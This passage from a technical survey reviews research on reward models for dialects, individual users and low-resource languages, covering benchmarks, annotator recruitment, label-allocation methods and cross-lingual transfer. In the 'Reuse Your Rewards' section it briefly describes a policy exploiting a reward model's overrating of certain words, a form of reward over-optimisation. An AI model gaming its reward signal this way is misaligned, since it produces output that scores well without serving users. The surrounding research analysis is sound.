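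In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models on African American Language, a variety of English with its own grammar and pronunciation. They took 1,843 comparisons from RewardBench, left out programming tasks, and rewrote the prompts and responses with rules that speakers of the variety had helped validate. All 17 models became less accurate, by 4 points on average and 7 at most.

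The drop was statistically significant for 12 of the models. The test used only comparisons that a model ranked correctly in one version and wrongly in the other. On 100 comparisons, a 4-point drop might mean that 10 rankings went from correct to wrong and 6 went from wrong to correct. Chance could easily produce that difference, but it would almost never produce the roughly 184 and 111 expected at the same rates on 1,843 comparisons. A developer with a small test set could therefore miss a drop of this size.

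Some of the errors were serious. One model scored a refusal higher than a response that gave a number when the prompt was "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?", but reversed that ranking when the prompt was "What my partner iPhone PIN?"

Mire and colleagues also compared score levels, and all 17 models scored the rewritten responses lower than the originals. But the rewriting rules may have produced unnatural text. In earlier research, linguistics students who spoke the variety rated respelled social media posts about 3 out of 5 for naturalness. On 2,365 pairs of texts in which people had written both versions, six models scored mainstream English significantly higher, nine scored African American Language higher, and two showed no significant difference. These texts had no prompts, which is unusual input for a reward model. Given these limitations, neither experiment establishes how the models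 score natural conversation in the dialect.

The models also tended to favour responses in mainstream English when the prompt was in African American Language. Whether that is an error depends on what speakers want. Some may prefer a chatbot that answers in their own variety, while others may find the imitation insulting. The benchmark's labels don't show which style speakers prefer, because nobody asked them.

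### Testing for individual users

Researchers usually can't collect even 100 test comparisons from a single user. If a reward model ranks 7 of one person's 10 comparisons correctly, the exact 95% confidence interval for its accuracy runs from about 35% to 93%. Researchers therefore pool the results over many users.

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests reward models on 2,830 questions about the arts, lifestyle and society, each from a different user. Every question has a rubric listing what the user wanted the answer to cover. Gemini-3-Flash wrote one response that followed the rubric and another that avoided it. Human annotators then scored how well each response met the user's needs on a scale from 1 to 5. The responses that followed the rubric averaged at least 4.84 in every domain, and the others averaged at most 1.49.

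The highest accuracy any model reached in the three domains was 75.94%, by Gemini-3-Flash on the lifestyle questions. When the same model also received each user's rubric, its accuracy rose to between 97.8% and 99.1%, so a model that knows what the user wants can easily tell the two responses in a pair apart.

In the main test, however, the models saw no information about the user. A score below 76% therefore measures how often a general idea of quality happens to match one person's preferences, and is weak evidence of a model's ability to personalise. The responses did differ somewhat in general quality, as annotators rated the preferred ones about 4.9 for helpfulness and the others between 4.3 and 4.6. Simple classifiers that used only stylistic features, such as sentence length or common function words, chose correctly 61% to 65% of the time. Gemini-3-Flash may also have had an advantage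 because it wrote the responses.

Giving the models information about the user did not close the gap. The accuracy of general reward models fell when Ma and colleagues added a user's past questions directly to the input. Using a separate model to first predict the user's rubric from those questions restored the lost accuracy and often raised it above the level without any user information. A developer testing a personalised reward model should measure its accuracy both with and without the user's history to see whether the history helps.

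The benchmark only weakly predicts which reward model will lead to the best responses. Among six reward models, the Spearman correlation between benchmark rank and response quality was 0.26 for best-of-16 selection and 0.37 for reinforcement learning. Two earlier personalised test sets had lower correlations, from 0.03 to 0.14. With only six models, a correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant, so none of these differs significantly from zero.

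The average over all users is precise to within about 3 points in each domain. But the benchmark has only one question per user, so it cannot show whether a model is wrong a quarter of the time for every user or always wrong for the same quarter of users.

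## Deciding whom to ask and which responses to show them

A developer who finds no adequate reward model has to collect new comparisons, usually far fewer than they would like. How much the developer learns depends on who the annotators are and which responses they see.

### Who has answered so far

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) used the crowdsourcing platform Prolific in late 2023 to recruit 1,500 people born in 75 countries. Participants described their background and what they wanted from a chatbot, then held about six conversations with language models, two on any subject, two on something important to them and two on a controversial topic. Up to four of 21 models answered each opening message, and the participant rated every answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". Four ratings give six comparisons and also record how much better one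 answer was than another. However, people use the slider differently, so two people who like an answer equally may rate it 60 and 80.

PRISM is less global than its number of countries suggests. Kirk and colleagues could match samples to census data only in the United Kingdom and the United States, and needed at least 300 people in each. Those two samples therefore make up about 40% of the participants. The other 900 or so came from 33 national studies, with an average of 27 people each. The dataset skews White, Western and educated, and everyone took part in English.

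*Community Alignment* is a larger dataset from Meta, which Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, collected in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. It covers fewer countries but has more data on each person:

| | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Countries | 75 (by birth) | 5 |
| Sets of responses judged | 27,172 | 233,319 |
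| Share not in English | 1% | 66% |
| Median conversations per annotator | 6 | 26 |
| Median sets judged per annotator | 19 | 67 |
| Prompts judged by at least 10 people | none | 2,582 |

In Community Alignment, annotators chose one response from a set of four, so each choice yields three comparisons. The dataset covers English, French, Italian, Portuguese and Hindi. Speakers of low-resource languages appear in either dataset only if they took part in another language.

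### Why annotators need responses that differ

Zhang and colleagues argue that recruiting diverse annotators is not enough, because the responses developers usually show them are too similar. To test this, they first measured how much people differ. The polling company YouGov recruited nationally representative samples totalling 15,000 people across the five countries. For each of 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel recommendations, the researchers curated three responses, one at each end of a value dimension and one balanced between them.

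Most of the prompts used two dimensions that Inglehart and Welzel derived from the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional values (religion and established beliefs) to secular-rational values (reason and social change). The other runs from survival values (economic and physical security) to self-expression values (individual autonomy).

For each of 20 prompts, participants picked one of four responses, one of which was the default answer of Llama-3.3-70B, an open model. Choosing a secular-rational or self-expression response scored 1, a balanced one 0.5 and a traditional or survival one 0. The average scores clustered around the middle, but every country had a substantial share of people on each side of both dimensions.

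Zhang and colleagues then had 21 language models answer the same prompts freely, and used GPT-4o to place the answers on the same scale. In English, almost all the models' scores were on the secular-rational and self-expression side. Only 41% of people scored at least as high as the lowest model score on both dimensions.

Some of the spread among people is probably due to chance, since each participant saw only about seven prompts on each dimension, but chance does not explain why the models all differ from the average person in the same direction. This difference was smaller in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some models moved towards traditional and survival values. A developer should therefore check the models in its own language.

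This similarity limits what annotators can reveal. Suppose a user writes that they are struggling with a loss. Some people would prefer an answer that draws on their faith, and others a secular one. If all four candidates are secular, a religious annotator can only pick the best secular answer, and the label doesn't record that they wanted a religious one. Hiring more religious annotators would not help. Such a dataset lacks the coverage that Zhu and colleagues' theory requires.

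Developers usually sample the candidates independently, with some randomness in the choice of each word, controlled by a setting called temperature. Averaged across the models, four responses sampled this way included at least one traditional response for 15% of prompts and at least one survival response for 30%. Annotators therefore could not have chosen a traditional response for about 85% of prompts. Changing the temperature did not reliably help, because more varied wording does not necessarily express more varied values.

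### Sampling responses that differ in their values

As a remedy, Zhang and colleagues propose negatively correlated sampling, in which the presence of one kind of response in a set makes another of the same kind less likely. They have one model write all four responses together and instruct it to produce responses "that represent diverse values". This raised the share of sets with a traditional response from 15% to 60% and the share with a survival response from 30% to 53%, although the instruction doesn't mention either kind.

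A second experiment tested whether the extra variety helps training. The researchers built three datasets from PRISM's opening prompts. The first used candidates sampled independently from Llama-3.3-70B, the second used PRISM's original responses from 21 models, and the third used negatively correlated candidates from Llama-3.3-70B alone. In each dataset, a GPT-4o judge labelled as preferred whichever response better matched a given value, such as traditional values. The researchers then tried to steer two Llama models towards that value with four methods, including DPO.

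The fine-tuned models' win rates against the original models stayed close to 50% when candidates were sampled independently, even from 21 models, but rose to about 70–90% when candidates were negatively correlated. The results improved for all four values, including the two the models already favoured.

The same judge labelled the training data and scored the results. That suits a test of the candidates, because everything else stays constant, but it does not show how well the models would learn real people's preferences. On 120 hand-labelled comparisons, the judge was right 86% of the time for traditional versus secular-rational values and 78% of the time for survival versus self-expression.

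The method also depends on which qualities the model varies. An instruction about values may produce four answers that express different views on religion but are equally formal. A developer who suspects that formality matters to speakers can ask for variation in formality directly and check a sample of the sets before paying anyone to label them.

Community Alignment collects human labels on negatively correlated candidate responses. In the first turn, three of the four responses are generated this way and the fourth is Llama's default response, so the data also contain the kind of answer that users would normally see. Annotators judged responses to prompts set by the researchers and to prompts of their own, and explained 44% of their choices.

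The set prompts let several people judge the same responses. To identify a consistent minority, a developer also has to see whether the same annotators disagree again on other prompts, and the larger number of choices per person helps with this. If someone prefers shorter answers 80% of the time, a developer can estimate that rate to within about 18 percentage points from 19 independent choices and to within about 10 from 67.

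### Sending human labels to the groups an LLM gets wrong

When an LLM judge can label everything cheaply, the developer can reserve human labelling for the people whose judgements the LLM predicts badly. Mehrotra, Visokay and Gligorić (2026) do this in *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks*, with a method they call perspective-driven inference. It estimates each group's average judgement, for example how offensive people over 50 find a set of comments. Developers could also use its rule for allocating human labels to collect comparisons for a reward model, though the paper does not train one.

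The LLM first labels every item. The researchers then collect some human labels at random and train a small model to predict the LLM's squared error from an annotator's age, gender and other characteristics. They choose further labels in batches, with a probability roughly proportional to the predicted error, and update the predictions after each batch. To estimate a group's average, they correct the LLM's labels using the human ones. They weight each human label in inverse proportion to its chance of selection, which offsets the oversampling of cases with high predicted error.

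If 90% of a population belongs to a majority and 10% to a minority, uniform sampling collects 180 of 200 labels from the majority and 20 from the minority. Suppose the LLM is wrong about 10% of the majority's choices and 40% of the minority's. The developer could collect the first 100 labels at random, 90 from the majority and 10 from the minority, and divide the other 100 in proportion to each group's size multiplied by the LLM's error rate for that group. The products are 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 for the majority and 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04 for the minority, so 69 of these labels come from the majority and 31 from the minority.

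The table compares the 95% margins of error, in percentage points, for the share of people who prefer response A. The margins are for evenly split groups, the hardest case to estimate, and are based only on the human labels, so a group with n labels has a margin of 1.96 × √(0.25/n).

| Allocation | Labels (majority / minority) | Majority | Minority | Whole population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 180 / 20 | ±7 | ±22 | ±6.9 |
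| Half uniform, half by LLM error | 159 / 41 | ±8 | ±15 | ±7.2 |
| Equal | 100 / 100 | ±10 | ±10 | ±8.9 |

Targeting reduces the minority's margin of error by almost a third and makes the other estimates only slightly less precise. An equal split would make the minority's estimate more precise still, but would reduce the majority's precision further. Under targeting, the minority supplies 20% of the labels, twice its share of the population. If the developer later pools the labels to train a reward model, they can correct this imbalance with weights or keep it to give the minority more influence.

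In practice, the gains were smaller. Mehrotra and colleagues tested the method on ratings of politeness and offensiveness, using 200 human labels out of 1,000 and GPT-5.2 as the LLM. People aged 50 and over were the hardest group to predict. For politeness, targeting raised the average number of labels from this group from 9.2 to 12.2 and reduced the error in the estimate of their average rating from 13.6 to 11.2 points. For offensiveness, the number of labels rose from 21.6 to 25.8, but the error fell only from 5.6 to 5.2 points, which could be chance over 20 trials.

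This made the estimates for other age groups less accurate. On offensiveness, the average error across age groups rose from 3.9 to 6.0 points. For people aged 18 to 34 it rose from 2.4 to 7.3, although they lost only about two of their 87 labels. The uneven weights probably contributed more to the error than the loss of labels, since a few heavily weighted labels can dominate an estimate. Both sampling methods were still far more accurate than the LLM alone, which was off by at least 24 points for the oldest group.

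Targeting can only help if the LLM's error differs between groups. In two further datasets, on irony and hate speech, Mehrotra and colleagues found no reliable difference and expected no advantage over uniform sampling. A developer can check for a difference with the initial random labels before committing the rest of the budget. Error may also be high because a group's members disagree with one another, not because the LLM misunderstands them. The rule then keeps selecting labels that even a better model could not have predicted.

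### Weighing one person's gain against another's

*Who Should We Listen to More?* (Ding, Gao and colleagues, 2026) allocates labels among individuals to build training data. Each individual is represented by a persona, a short description of a person that a language model uses to predict their choices. A base model gives the probability p that the persona prefers the first of two responses. The developer can replace some of these predictions with real labels, and the rest stay in the training data as pseudo-labels (labels assigned by a model).

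The objective has two parts. A persona's utility U measures how accurate its labels are:

U = 1 − (sum of (p − y)² over its unlabelled comparisons) / M,

where y is 1 if the persona really prefers the first response and 0 otherwise, and M is its total number of comparisons. A real label removes that comparison's error. Social welfare then adds up the utilities of all personas:

J = Σ w · (U + ε)^ρ / ρ.

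The weight w lets the developer favour a chosen group, and ε is a small constant. The exponent ρ sets how much more an improvement counts when it goes to someone whose labels are poor. At ρ = 1 the same improvement counts equally for everyone, and a lower ρ favours people with low utility. The experiments use ρ = −5 and ε = 0.5, so an improvement counts about 26% more for a persona with a utility of 0.77 than for one with 0.82.

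Welfare-aware preference acquisition estimates the base model's error from the predictions of three stronger models, because the true choices are unknown until someone is asked. Suppose the base model gives a 90% probability that a persona prefers the first response, but the stronger models average 40%. The expected squared error is 0.4 × 0.1² + 0.6 × 0.9² = 0.49. If the stronger models also averaged 90%, it would be 0.09. If the base model's prediction is 50%, the expected error is 0.25 whatever the stronger models predict. The method collects labels first where the base model is confident and probably wrong, whereas common methods collect them where a model is least certain.

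At each step, it collects the label with the largest estimated gain in welfare and updates that persona's utility. Ding and colleagues prove that this procedure finds the best allocation for the estimated objective. Each label adds a fixed amount to one persona's utility, and further gains to the same persona never become more valuable, so an early choice never has to be undone. The proof does not guarantee that the estimates are right.

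The main tests used Roleplay, a collection of personas with synthetic preferences, and 20% of the comparisons received real labels. Labelling a random 20% removes about 20% of the error. On the personas from Africa, with equal weights, the new method removed 47% of the error, raising average utility from 81.9% to 90.4%. The best competing method reached 87.4%.

Doubling the weight of a random tenth of the personas, with ρ = 1, gave them over a third of the labels. In the 90/10 population above, the same share would be more than 67 of the 200 labels. Those personas' utility rose by 9 to 10 points, while the average and the utility of the worst-served tenth both fell. Lowering ρ to −5 moderated the effect of the extra weight. With equal weights, however, lowering ρ raised the utility of the worst-served tenth by less than 0.3 points, so almost all the benefit in that case came from finding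 wrong labels.

Ding and colleagues also trained language models on the resulting data with DPO. With real labels for a fifth of the comparisons, their method achieved 75% to 86% of the average improvement from using real labels for all of them, compared with 50% to 59% for the strongest competing method. The two methods differed by only 0.3 to 0.5 points, which suggests that even a full set of real labels improved the average by only about one to two points. On the two collections where the researchers varied the priorities, the choice of priorities changed each measure of the trained model by at most 0.13 points for the personas in the training data.

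The researchers simulated asking people for labels by hiding the dataset's existing labels and revealing those that each method selected. The method also needs stronger models whose mistakes about a person differ from the base model's. If all available models misjudged a community in the same way, the method would estimate a low error for that community and direct labels elsewhere.

### Recruiting through people who speak the language

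An allocation rule is only useful if the developer can reach the people it selects. Crowdsourcing platforms often have too few speakers of a low-resource language, as the AfriHate project found. Azime, Alabi and colleagues (2026) recruited annotators for *AFRIGUARD*, a safety dataset in ten African languages and English, through a network of African AI researchers. A coordinator for each language oversaw the hiring of three native speakers and guided and validated their work. The annotators signed contracts, received training and completed trial tasks before they began.

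The approach covered languages with very little text online. In one large collection of web text, Wolof had 5 megabytes and Twi 25, compared with 2,400 for Swahili. All the teams lived in the countries concerned, which helped them catch mistakes an outsider might miss. Grok 3 wrote the scenarios on which the dataset is based. Annotators judged only about 85% of the Senegalese scenarios plausible, compared with about 99% or more of those for the other languages.

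Most of the annotators had backgrounds in linguistics, translation or education. This background helps them check language, but they may care more about correct grammar than other speakers do. Three annotators per language are also too few to represent minority preferences reliably. A developer collecting preferences could keep the coordinators and ask them to recruit more people from different regions, age groups and occupations.

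A project that collects preferences should not copy the way AfriGuard handled disagreement. AfriGuard's annotators labelled prompts as safe or unsafe and assigned them to ten categories. When agreement in a language was low, the team told the annotators and asked them to review their work, without identifying the items they disagreed on. Afterwards, all three annotators agreed on 98.8% of the safety labels and 97.0% of the categories, averaged over the languages, and in Wolof they agreed on every item in both tasks. Such a review can remove careless mistakes when everyone applies the same definitions. With preferences, it would encourage people to guess what the others chose, and the minority's view could disappear from the data.

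### Learning from choices made in play

People also reveal preferences when they choose for their own enjoyment. *Rushes* (Xu, Leandro and colleagues, 2026) recorded 44,226 decisions by 8,167 players of six story games written by GPT-4o. At each turning point, a player usually chose one of four ways to continue, and the story followed that choice. The players were unpaid volunteers from Xbox Insiders, a programme for testing new features. Each decision gives up to three comparisons between the chosen option and another, or about 130,000 in total.

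These choices have an advantage over survey answers because players get what they choose. In PRISM's survey, the qualities participants said they valued in a chatbot correlated only weakly with those they later gave as reasons for preferring a response, although differences between the two tasks may partly explain this.

Players' choices show some shared preference. Always picking the most popular option predicted 36.4% of held-out decisions, against 25.4% for random guessing. The choices contain much less evidence about individual taste. A recommendation method that used each player's past choices reached only 37.7%, and GPT-5 with the player's history reached 34.2%, which is worse than always picking the most popular option. The average player made about five decisions, which leaves little to learn from.

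Players' choices in one game also seemed to be a poor guide to their choices in another. The recommendation method predicted 38.9% of decisions when it had earlier choices from the same game, but 29.1% when it had only choices from other games. Xu and colleagues conclude that preferences depend heavily on context. Another possible reason is that many of the decisions predicted from other games came near the start of a new game, where even predicting the most popular option was right only about 30% of the time.

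A decision shows what a player wanted to happen next, but not why. Someone may attack a character out of curiosity, because the other options looked dull, or to see an ending they had missed. The decision also doesn't show whether the same person would want a chatbot to be blunt, or which of two medical answers they would trust. The players were also people who enjoy games and read English. Xu and colleagues expect the system to work less well in other languages, so a developer would first have to make sure that a model can write engaging stories in the language they need.

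## Using comparisons from other languages

Even a well-run collection effort in a low-resource language may yield only a few hundred comparisons, while developers can download millions in English. The English comparisons can help because most reward models are built on language models trained on text in many languages. What a reward model learns about good answers in one language often carries over to another, which researchers call cross-lingual transfer. Transfer methods differ mainly in how much data they need from the target language, where the developer wants to use the reward model.

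### Reusing a reward model without any new data

A developer with no comparisons in the target language can use a reward model trained in another language. Wu, Balashankar and colleagues (2024) tested this on two tasks in *Reuse Your Rewards*. For summarisation, they trained reward models on human ratings in German, English, Spanish, Russian, Turkish and Vietnamese. For dialogue, they used human preferences in English, Spanish and Russian. They then used each reward model to improve a language model's output in the other languages, with best-of-N selection for both tasks and also reinforcement learning for summarisation.

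Fluent speakers compared the language model's output with and without the reward model, and in the best cases they preferred the output with it more than 70% of the time. They judged only some pairs of languages, with 100 or 250 examples each, and on 100 examples a 70% win rate has a margin of error of about 9 points. An LLM judge covered all 30 pairs for summarisation, where best-of-N had an average win rate of 58.8%. Machine-translating the ratings and training a new reward model for each target language did no better, at 57.5%.

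A reward model from another language sometimes did better than one trained on ratings in the target language. Wu and colleagues suspect that over-optimisation is the cause. A reward model may overrate certain words of its own language, and a policy writing in that language can exploit the error, but a policy writing in another language rarely produces those words. To test this, they predicted the reward models' scores from only the words in each text. The words explained 65% of the variation when a model scored its own language and 63% when it scored another, a difference too small to confirm or rule out the explanation.

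English was most often the best source language. The ranking of source languages was fairly stable across target languages, so a source that works well for one target is a reasonable choice for another. But Wu and colleagues tested 123 linguistic features, such as grammar and pronunciation, and none reliably predicted which source would work. A reward model's accuracy on held-out ratings in the target language also correlated only weakly with its usefulness (Kendall's τ of about 0.1), so a developer choosing between source languages should compare the resulting outputs as well.

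Hong, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-lingual Transfer of Reward Models in Multilingual Alignment*, compared training reward models on English data with training them on data in the target language. They machine-translated 86,000 English comparisons into Spanish, Italian, Korean and Chinese, and trained a separate reward model on each version, including the English original. On translated versions of RewardBench, the English-trained models were on average 2.6 to 6.0 points more accurate than the models trained in the target language. This held in every language and for both of the small language models they started from.

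With Llama-3.2-3B as the starting point, the English-trained model had the higher average in Chinese but was worse at conversation. It ranked 54.7% of the chat items correctly, against 68.7% for the Chinese-trained model. It came out ahead overall because it scored 79.3% on the reasoning items, which include programming and mathematics, against 52.6%. Without the reasoning items, the Chinese-trained models lead by 2 to 3 points. All the target-language models were trained on machine translations, so the experiment shows that original English data can beat translated data, but not that it can beat comparisons made by Korean or Chinese speakers.

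Hong and colleagues also used the reward models to label responses to 10,000 translated prompts, then trained Qwen2.5-7B on the labels with DPO. Training on the English-trained reward model's labels raised Qwen2.5-7B's win rate against GPT-4-Turbo by up to 9.3 points (in Spanish) and worked at least as well as training on the target-language reward model's labels in all four languages.

### Why transfer works, and where it breaks down

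A reward model computes its score from the language model's internal representation of a text, which is a long list of numbers. If a rude answer in English and its Korean translation have similar representations, a final layer that has learned to penalise the first will also penalise the second. Training can damage these representations. To measure this, Hong and colleagues gave each model the same text in five languages, stacked the five representations in a matrix, and divided the largest singular value by the sum of all five, σ₁ / (σ₁ + … + σ₅). This ratio approaches 1 when the representations become nearly identical up to scale and the model has lost most of the differences between languages. Training on English kept the ratio closest to the original model's, and training on Korean raised it most. This fits the accuracy results, although noise from machine translation could have contributed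 to both.

The explanation depends on the language model understanding the target language. All the languages in these two studies have plenty of text online. *RELIC* (Ghosal, Singh and colleagues, 2025) tested reward models on four Indian languages and found that they did worst on Bodo, Santali and Manipuri. One prompt was a request for lessons in hotwiring cars. In English and Hindi, a widely used open reward model scored the safe response above the unsafe one. In Bodo, it gave the unsafe response −2.45 and the safe one −3.64, which under the Bradley–Terry model is a predicted 77% probability that the unsafe response is preferred.

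On a test set of 700 safety items in Bodo, the model was right 54% of the time, little better than guessing. In Santali it was right 44% of the time, which is too far below 50% to be chance. Best-of-N selection with such a model would be useless in Bodo and would lead to worse responses being chosen in Santali.

### One judge trained on many languages

A developer can also use an evaluator already trained on many languages. In *MR3*, Anugraha, Hung and colleagues (2025) trained a family of LLM judges on 100,000 examples in 72 languages. Each judge receives the task, a rubric and one or more responses, then writes its reasoning, a short explanation and a verdict.

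Anugraha and colleagues started from over 3 million public examples and had GPT-OSS-120B, a large open model, write the reasoning for each in three ways: with instructions and reasoning in English, with instructions in the target language and reasoning in English, and with both in the target language. They kept an example only if all three attempts reached the correct verdict, and discarded those that a smaller model solved every time. They then trained Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters on the remaining examples, from easiest to hardest.

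The 14-billion-parameter judge reportedly performs about as well as GPT-OSS-120B, a model roughly nine times as large. In a separate study, 20 annotators in 12 languages often preferred the new judges' written reasoning to that of earlier judges, even in very low-resource languages absent from the training data. But people can prefer an explanation that supports the wrong verdict, so developers still have to measure accuracy. English remained the best language for instructions and reasoning, so developers don't need to translate the rubric first.

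Only two of the six sources record human preferences, so covering 72 languages does not mean having preference data from all 72. The other four contain knowledge questions, mathematics and programming problems with right answers, or safety labels. The filter also removes every comparison on which GPT-OSS-120B disagreed with the human label. Some of those labels were surely mistakes, but others may have recorded local preferences that the large model did not capture.

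### With about 100 comparisons: meta-learning

A hundred comparisons are too few to train a reward model from scratch, but they can be enough to adapt one that starts from suitable weights. Let L(φ; τ) be the Bradley–Terry loss of a reward model with weights φ on comparisons in language τ. Multitask training, the ordinary way to train on several languages at once, minimises the average loss across them. Meta-learning aims for weights from which a little further training leads to a low loss. *Meta-Learning Preferences for Multilingual LLM Alignment* (Lin, Son and colleagues, 2026) does this with MAML (model-agnostic meta-learning), which repeats two steps.

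In the inner step, each language in a batch gets its own copy of the weights, and the copy trains briefly on a sample of comparisons in that language:

φ_τ = φ − α ∇L(φ; τ).

In the outer step, the method tests each copy on fresh comparisons in the same language and uses the results to move the original weights:

φ ← φ − (η/B) Σ ∇L(φ_τ; τ).

Here ∇L is the gradient (the direction in which the loss rises fastest), α and η are step sizes, and B is the number of languages in the batch. After many rounds, the developer adapts the weights to the target language by ordinary training on its few comparisons:

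φ ← φ − η ∇L(φ; target).

With α = 0, the copies never move and the procedure is multitask training. To see what the inner step changes, suppose the model has one weight and each language has a quadratic loss, lowest at 0 for language A and at 10 for language B. One inner step covers half the distance to the best value in A but only a tenth of it in B. Multitask training settles at about 1.7, because A's loss is steeper. MAML settles at about 2.6, closer to B, because the inner step quickly makes up the distance in A. After one step of adaptation, the combined loss is 12% lower from the MAML starting point than from the multitask one.

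Lin and colleagues call the version for reward models MAML-RLHF. In MAML-DPO, φ is the weights of the language model itself and L is the DPO loss. Their main data came from Okapi, which has more than 40,000 comparisons in each of about 26 languages. They meta-trained mostly on four Romance languages, with 12,000 to 16,000 comparisons from each, and then adapted the result with 100 comparisons from another language.

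The table shows win rates against the untrained policy for Gemma 3 270M, a very small language model, trained with the full reward-model pipeline.

| Target language | 100 comparisons only | Multitask first | MAML-RLHF first |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 49.1% | 64.6% | 66.2% |
| Catalan | 50.0% | 63.0% | 63.3% |
| Romanian | 60.3% | 63.4% | 85.2% |
| Slovak | 76.2% | 75.6% | 77.3% |
| Arabic | 50.7% | 59.3% | 76.9% |
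| Indonesian | 48.7% | 44.2% | 82.1% |

The largest improvement over training on the 100 comparisons alone was 33.4 points, in Indonesian. In French and Catalan, almost all of the benefit came from the data in other languages, and MAML added less than 2 points to multitask training. Gains were also smaller when Lin and colleagues used a larger model. On BLOOM, which has 7.1 billion parameters, MAML-DPO beat plain DPO by 5 to 8 points and multitask training by 1 to 5.

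With 8,000 target-language comparisons, MAML-DPO still led on BLOOM in all three languages tested, but with 40,000, multitask training overtook it, scoring 73.7% against 71.4% in French, 71.1% against 68.2% in Catalan and 69.6% against 67.3% in Romanian. Lin and colleagues note that the meta-training data contained fewer than 20,000 comparisons, so its influence should fade as target-language data accumulates. That explains why the advantage shrinks but not why multitask training, which used the same data, moved ahead. The team reports no error bars for these runs, and a gap of 2 or 3 points on 1,000 prompts could be chance in any one language, although multitask training led in all three.

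Their theory gives no general reason to prefer MAML to multitask training either. For simplified models, they prove that MAML-DPO adapts faster than plain DPO if α is small enough. To prove that it also adapts faster than multitask training, they need a further condition on how the best weights for each language lie relative to one another.

### How far to trust the 100-comparison results

Lin and colleagues simulated scarcity by withholding data. French, Romanian and Indonesian have plenty of text for a language model to learn from, and even Kannada and Malayalam, two other target languages, have over 40,000 comparisons each in Okapi. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about a language such as Bodo, for which the language model itself is weak.

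The method also used data beyond the 100 comparisons and the foreign preference data. For BLOOM, the researchers stopped training where loss was lowest on separate validation comparisons. A developer with only 100 comparisons would have to take these out of the training set. For MAML-RLHF, they meta-trained the policy on example answers in other languages, so the 33.4 points can't all be attributed to the reward model.

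The judge was another reward model, trained on the entire preference dataset. A high win rate means that 100 comparisons brought the policy close to what the full dataset rewards. This is a fair test of data efficiency, but any bias in the labels affects both training and judging. The paper's description of the dataset gives its size and origin but not who chose the preferred responses. If a language model chose them, the win rates measure agreement with that model rather than with speakers, so anyone relying on the results would need to check who did.

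The untrained Gemma model was also a weak baseline, and a policy can win many comparisons against it by answering in the right language. When asked in Romanian for three marketing strategies, the untrained model replied in English, mostly with questions. The MAML-DPO version answered mainly in Romanian, but with malformed phrases and repetition.

Lin and colleagues found that the choice of source languages hardly mattered. Adapting to French worked about as well after meta-training on Vietnamese, Indonesian, Arabic and Hindi as after meta-training on Romance languages. Similarly, grammatical features did not predict transfer in Wu and colleagues' experiments. This would help developers whose language has no well-resourced relatives. But Okapi's prompts all derive from a single English collection. If its labels also come from a single source, the languages differ in wording but not in preferences,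 and distance between languages would matter less than it does between real communities.

### With about 1,000 labelled responses: choosing examples for the prompt

Language models can learn from examples placed in their prompt, without changing their weights. Ghosal and colleagues used this to help existing reward models with the four Indian languages. They placed labelled examples from a related language with more data, such as Hindi or Bengali, before the response to be scored. Randomly chosen examples helped little and sometimes reduced accuracy, so they trained a small model, called a retriever, to select the examples.

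RELIC, their method, needs 1,000 responses in the target language, each marked good or bad, and 5,000 in each related language. The responses don't have to come in pairs that answer the same prompt. For each target-language response y to a prompt x, training proceeds as follows:

1. The retriever finds the 25 most similar good examples and the 25 most similar bad ones in the related language, which combine into 625 pairs.
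2. The reward model scores y once with each pair e in front of the prompt, which gives s(e) = r([e, x], y).
3. The best pair e* is the one with the highest l · s(e), where l is +1 if y is good and −1 if it is bad. It raises the score of a good response, or lowers that of a bad one, more than any other pair.
4. The retriever learns to rank e* first by minimising −log [exp(u·v(e*)) / Σ exp(u·v(e))], where u is its representation of the target-language item, v(e) its representation of a pair, and the sum runs over all 625 pairs.

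The table shows pairwise accuracy on translated safety comparisons with an 8-billion-parameter reward model. The earlier retriever, EPR, learned only to find relevant examples.

| Language | No examples | Random examples | EPR | RELIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bodo | 54.3% | 55.4% | 58.7% | 64.3% |
| Santali | 43.8% | 45.9% | 46.7% | 67.9% |
| Manipuri | 47.9% | 45.4% | 54.2% | 62.8% |
| Odia | 62.5% | 56.5% | 71.7% | 77.7% |

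With 700 test items, each figure has a margin of error of 3 to 4 points, so most of the improvements are too large to be due to chance. On two other translated datasets, RELIC reached only 58% to 68%, and a reward model that misranks a third of safety comparisons is not safe to use as a filter.

Much of the gain came from making better use of the target-language labels. Averaged over the four languages, accuracy was 52.1% without examples and 68.1% with RELIC. When Ghosal and colleagues trained the retriever without access to the related languages, accuracy was 64.3%. Examples from those languages therefore added about 4 of the 16 points.

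RELIC's results also call for caution because it selects examples separately for each of the two responses in a comparison. The reward model therefore scores the responses after different prompts, and scores for different prompts are not normally comparable. During training, the retriever learned to find examples that raise the scores of good responses and lower those of bad ones. It may thus have learned from the 1,000 labels to tell good responses from bad ones by itself, and a simple classifier trained on the same labels might do as well. Ghosal and colleagues compared RELIC only with other ways of choosing examples and with using no examples, and they did not train a policy on the scores.

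### Matching the method to the data

A developer with no labels in the target language can use a test set of a few hundred comparisons to check whether an English-trained reward model or a multilingual judge works in that language, as in Spanish, or fails, as in Bodo. If accuracy is well above chance, the developer can reuse the model at no extra cost. If it is close to chance, more English preference data is unlikely to help until the underlying language model improves.

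At the crowdworker price of $1.30 each, another 100 comparisons for training would cost $130. The sensible way to use them is to adapt a model already trained on several languages. Multitask training is the simpler way to produce that model, but trying MAML as well takes little extra compute. Lin and colleagues meta-trained a BLOOM reward model in 10 hours on one GPU, against 8 hours for multitask training, and adapted it to a new language in 15 minutes. The same starting model can be adapted to many target languages.

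RELIC suits a developer who has about 1,000 labelled responses and cannot retrain the reward model. For a developer who can retrain it, adapting a multitask model on the same labels is also worth trying, since these studies did not compare the two methods. With tens of thousands of comparisons in the target language, multitask training followed by ordinary training works at least as well as MAML on the larger model, and it is simpler.

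### What other languages cannot supply

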